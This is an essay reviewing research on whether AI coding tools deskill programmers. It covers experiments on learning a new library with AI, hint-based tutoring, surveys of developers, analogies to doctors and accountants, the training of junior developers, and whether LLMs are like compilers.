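Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. When people say AI is deskilling programmers, they may mean that beginners never learn to program well, that experienced programmers lose what they knew, or that the profession loses knowledge because too few people still practise it. These claims need different evidence. An experiment on students is weak evidence about a programmer as experienced as Blow, and if companies stopped hiring beginners, the profession could run short of experts even though nobody's skills had declined.

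The usual explanation is that people learn by getting stuck. A program fails, the programmer guesses why, and testing the guess exposes something they had misunderstood. If a tool writes working code at the first attempt, the programmer doesn't get this practice. Ashley Willis, a developer whom Willison quotes, learned a lot by "chasing bugs in broken tutorials" and worried that newcomers would miss this. A mentor replied that debugging AI-generated code is much like joining an old project and making sense of other people's decisions. That's a fair reply if newcomers debug the code themselves, but they can instead paste the error message back into the tool.

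### Learning a new library with AI

The most direct test is an experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All of them could search the web, and half could also use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer if asked.

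The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without using AI.

In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), participants who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The median participant in the AI group had encountered one error, compared with three in the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

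One of those errors shows how the learning might happen. To run a function alongside others, a programmer passes Trio the function itself. Python programmers normally call a function by putting brackets after its name, but doing that here passes Trio the wrong kind of object, and the program stops with a "TypeError". Working out why teaches the programmer the difference between passing a function and calling it, which Trio depends on and which they may never notice if an assistant writes the code correctly.

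Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
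| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. So the overall gap seems to come entirely from people who relied on the assistant instead of working things out themselves. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the first 12 may have been better programmers to begin with.

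Blow thinks people come to understand a problem by writing the code. In this experiment, nine participants pasted in the assistant's code and nine retyped it by hand. The two groups scored about the same on the quiz, which suggests that typing isn't the useful part of writing code.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio afterwards. They also already knew how to program, so the experiment didn't test how AI affects people who are learning to. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced programmers may also learn less about an unfamiliar tool when they use AI.

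In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to an LLM, but adds that they may do more tasks. If they learned 75% as much from each task, they would need to finish a third more tasks to learn the same amount. He doubts that doing more tasks fully makes up for working through code by hand. It seems especially unlikely to do so for debugging, because people may learn less about debugging from ten tasks in which nothing goes wrong than from one that fails.

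In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some used a coding agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built a more accurate game and finished sooner, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand their code the least.

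The students then had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from a better game. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, they did worse than the other students. For someone who just wants a working game, the agent was the better choice. The harm would show up later, if the students kept building on code they didn't understand.

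### Using AI to learn

AI tools can also teach, and how much people learn seems to depend on whether the tool gives them answers or hints. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in high-school mathematics in which ordinary ChatGPT raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% in an exam without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades and did not lower exam grades.

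In trials with 1,222 people, Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily once they lost access to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of this modest gain lasted a week, and the people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

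Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he treated solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries as signs of it. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed more of this pattern generally improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation increase in the pattern. There was no clear difference among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI.

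Yao suggests that the elite users practised with AI while many others used it instead of practising. That may be right, but good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without AI, so the pattern is weak evidence of AI use. The effect is also smaller than we would expect if AI were producing a generation of programmers who can't program.

A beginner could therefore learn faster with AI than without it, but only by choosing the slower way of using it, often with a deadline approaching. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) advises newcomers to form their own hypothesis before prompting, predict what might fail and sometimes solve the problem by hand. Before agents, newcomers got much of this practice by doing the job.

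### What experienced programmers lose

Many working programmers think their skills are slipping. In the survey behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a problem, though the paper notes that their answers don't measure ability. Developers told 404 Media much the same in *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*. They could be wrong about their skills, as the developers in METR's first trial were about their speed.

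Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they read less documentation, spent less time stepping through code with a debugger and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they said they still found and fixed bugs, and solved hard problems independently, about as much as before. If that's accurate, they are still practising some of the skills people most fear they will lose.

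*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared the work of 669 developers before and after their projects adopted agents. After adoption, the developers put in about as much coding effort as before and did somewhat more testing. Their code reviews became faster and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects without agents. This is evidence against the idea that agents make people lazy, but it doesn't show how well the developers would work without agents.

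Nobody seems to have tested experienced programmers without AI before and after a long period of relying on it. The closest evidence comes from doctors who do colonoscopies with AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

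A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either. The trial was small, but together the two studies leave it unclear whether AI weakens doctors' skills.

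Even a clear result might not carry over to programming. These doctors still did the whole examination and watched the screen throughout, whereas a programmer can hand the entire job to an agent, which suggests programmers could lose more skill. But forgetting may matter less in programming, because a programmer can usually stop and look things up, while a doctor has to notice a polyp as it passes.

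Accountants may be a better comparison, because software took over whole tasks from them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Experienced programmers will probably also forget some of what they stop doing, but it's harder to say whether they'll need those skills.

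### Who trains the next experts

In 2019, Blow worried that the profession would stop producing people with rare knowledge. AI could cause this without making any expert less skilled. *Vibe Coding* cites payroll data showing that by September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% from its late-2022 peak. The review argues that companies that don't hire juniors now won't have seniors in five to ten years.

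The fall began around ChatGPT's release, when AI could replace far less of a junior's work than it can now, so AI probably isn't the whole cause. But each company does have a reason to leave training to others, because training a junior costs money and a competitor can hire them once they're useful. AI makes this worse by doing the simple tasks that used to cover part of that cost. A programmer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) describes a catch-22 in which using AI well takes an experienced engineer, and becoming one requires working without AI doing everything.

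It is too early to tell whether the shortage will happen. The average skill of people who write software is a poor warning sign, because newcomers making small apps will lower it even if no one loses any knowledge. A better measure would be how many people can still do difficult work, such as writing a game engine or a compiler, and how old they are.

### Is an LLM like a compiler?

Programmers have lost skills because of new tools before, without much harm. John Carmack, who programmed *Doom*, wrote his first games by working out machine code by hand on graph paper. In a post that Willison quotes, he says progress has made that work "as irrelevant as chariot wheel maintenance". He accepts that the skill disappeared, but argues that good games no longer needed it. He expects AI tools to help the best developers do even more.

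The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks, because a compiler doesn't have to guess what the programmer wants. A language like C has a written specification of what each instruction means. If a valid program behaves differently from the specification, the compiler is wrong, and anyone can show this without asking what the programmer intended. The specification leaves some cases undefined, and compilers handle those in surprising ways, but programmers can learn which to avoid.

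If someone asks an LLM to log users out after 30 minutes of inactivity, the request leaves open whether watching a video counts as activity and what happens to a half-finished form. The LLM has to choose, and its code may run perfectly and still delete an hour of someone's typing. No specification settles whether that is a bug, so someone has to compare the result with what they meant, and they may not have thought about forms until they lost one. A more reliable LLM would make fewer coding mistakes, but it would still have to fill in whatever the request left out.

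LLMs also differ from compilers in what programmers keep. Programmers using a compiler keep the code they wrote and can throw away the machine code, because they can regenerate it, whereas those using an LLM usually keep the generated code and throw away the prompt. The next person then has to change code that nobody wrote, as if Carmack's successors had to maintain the compiler's output. The comparison would hold better if teams kept a precise description of what they wanted and had the LLM rebuild the program from it.

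This doesn't mean that everyone must be able to write the code. Managers have always asked programmers for software they couldn't write themselves, and they face the same problem of saying what they mean. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports from discussions with researchers and practitioners that checking software is becoming more important as agents write more of it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) calls the new job of directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces "supervisory engineering work".

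So the needed skills are probably shifting towards design and checking. But checking code currently depends on being able to debug it, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging. Programmers who learned to debug before AI can move into supervision fairly easily, but beginners have to learn debugging some other way.

### If agents do the checking too

Companies have a strong reason to have AI check code as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at one company for 28 months, until AI wrote most of their code and human review couldn't keep up. One agent can already look for faults in another's work. If agents become better at this than people, it could do little harm for most programmers to lose the ability to debug, as they lost the ability to write machine code.

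Agents would still struggle to catch a misunderstanding that they share. If one agent takes "inactivity" to mean not touching the keyboard, a second may read the request the same way and approve the code. The person who asked for the program can catch this by using it, even if they can't read code. They are much less likely to catch a fault that appears only under heavy load, like the one in Ronacher's rate limiter, so they would have to trust the agents to catch it.

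Somebody also has to decide when to trust the agents to check software. One way is to compare their judgments with those of skilled people, which works only while such people exist. Another is to record how often approved software fails, which takes less expertise but finds problems after they have hurt someone. A profession that relied on agents for checking might need only a few people who could check software themselves, much as it now needs few compiler writers. But those few would need years of practice on work that an agent could do faster, and an employer would have to pay for that practice.
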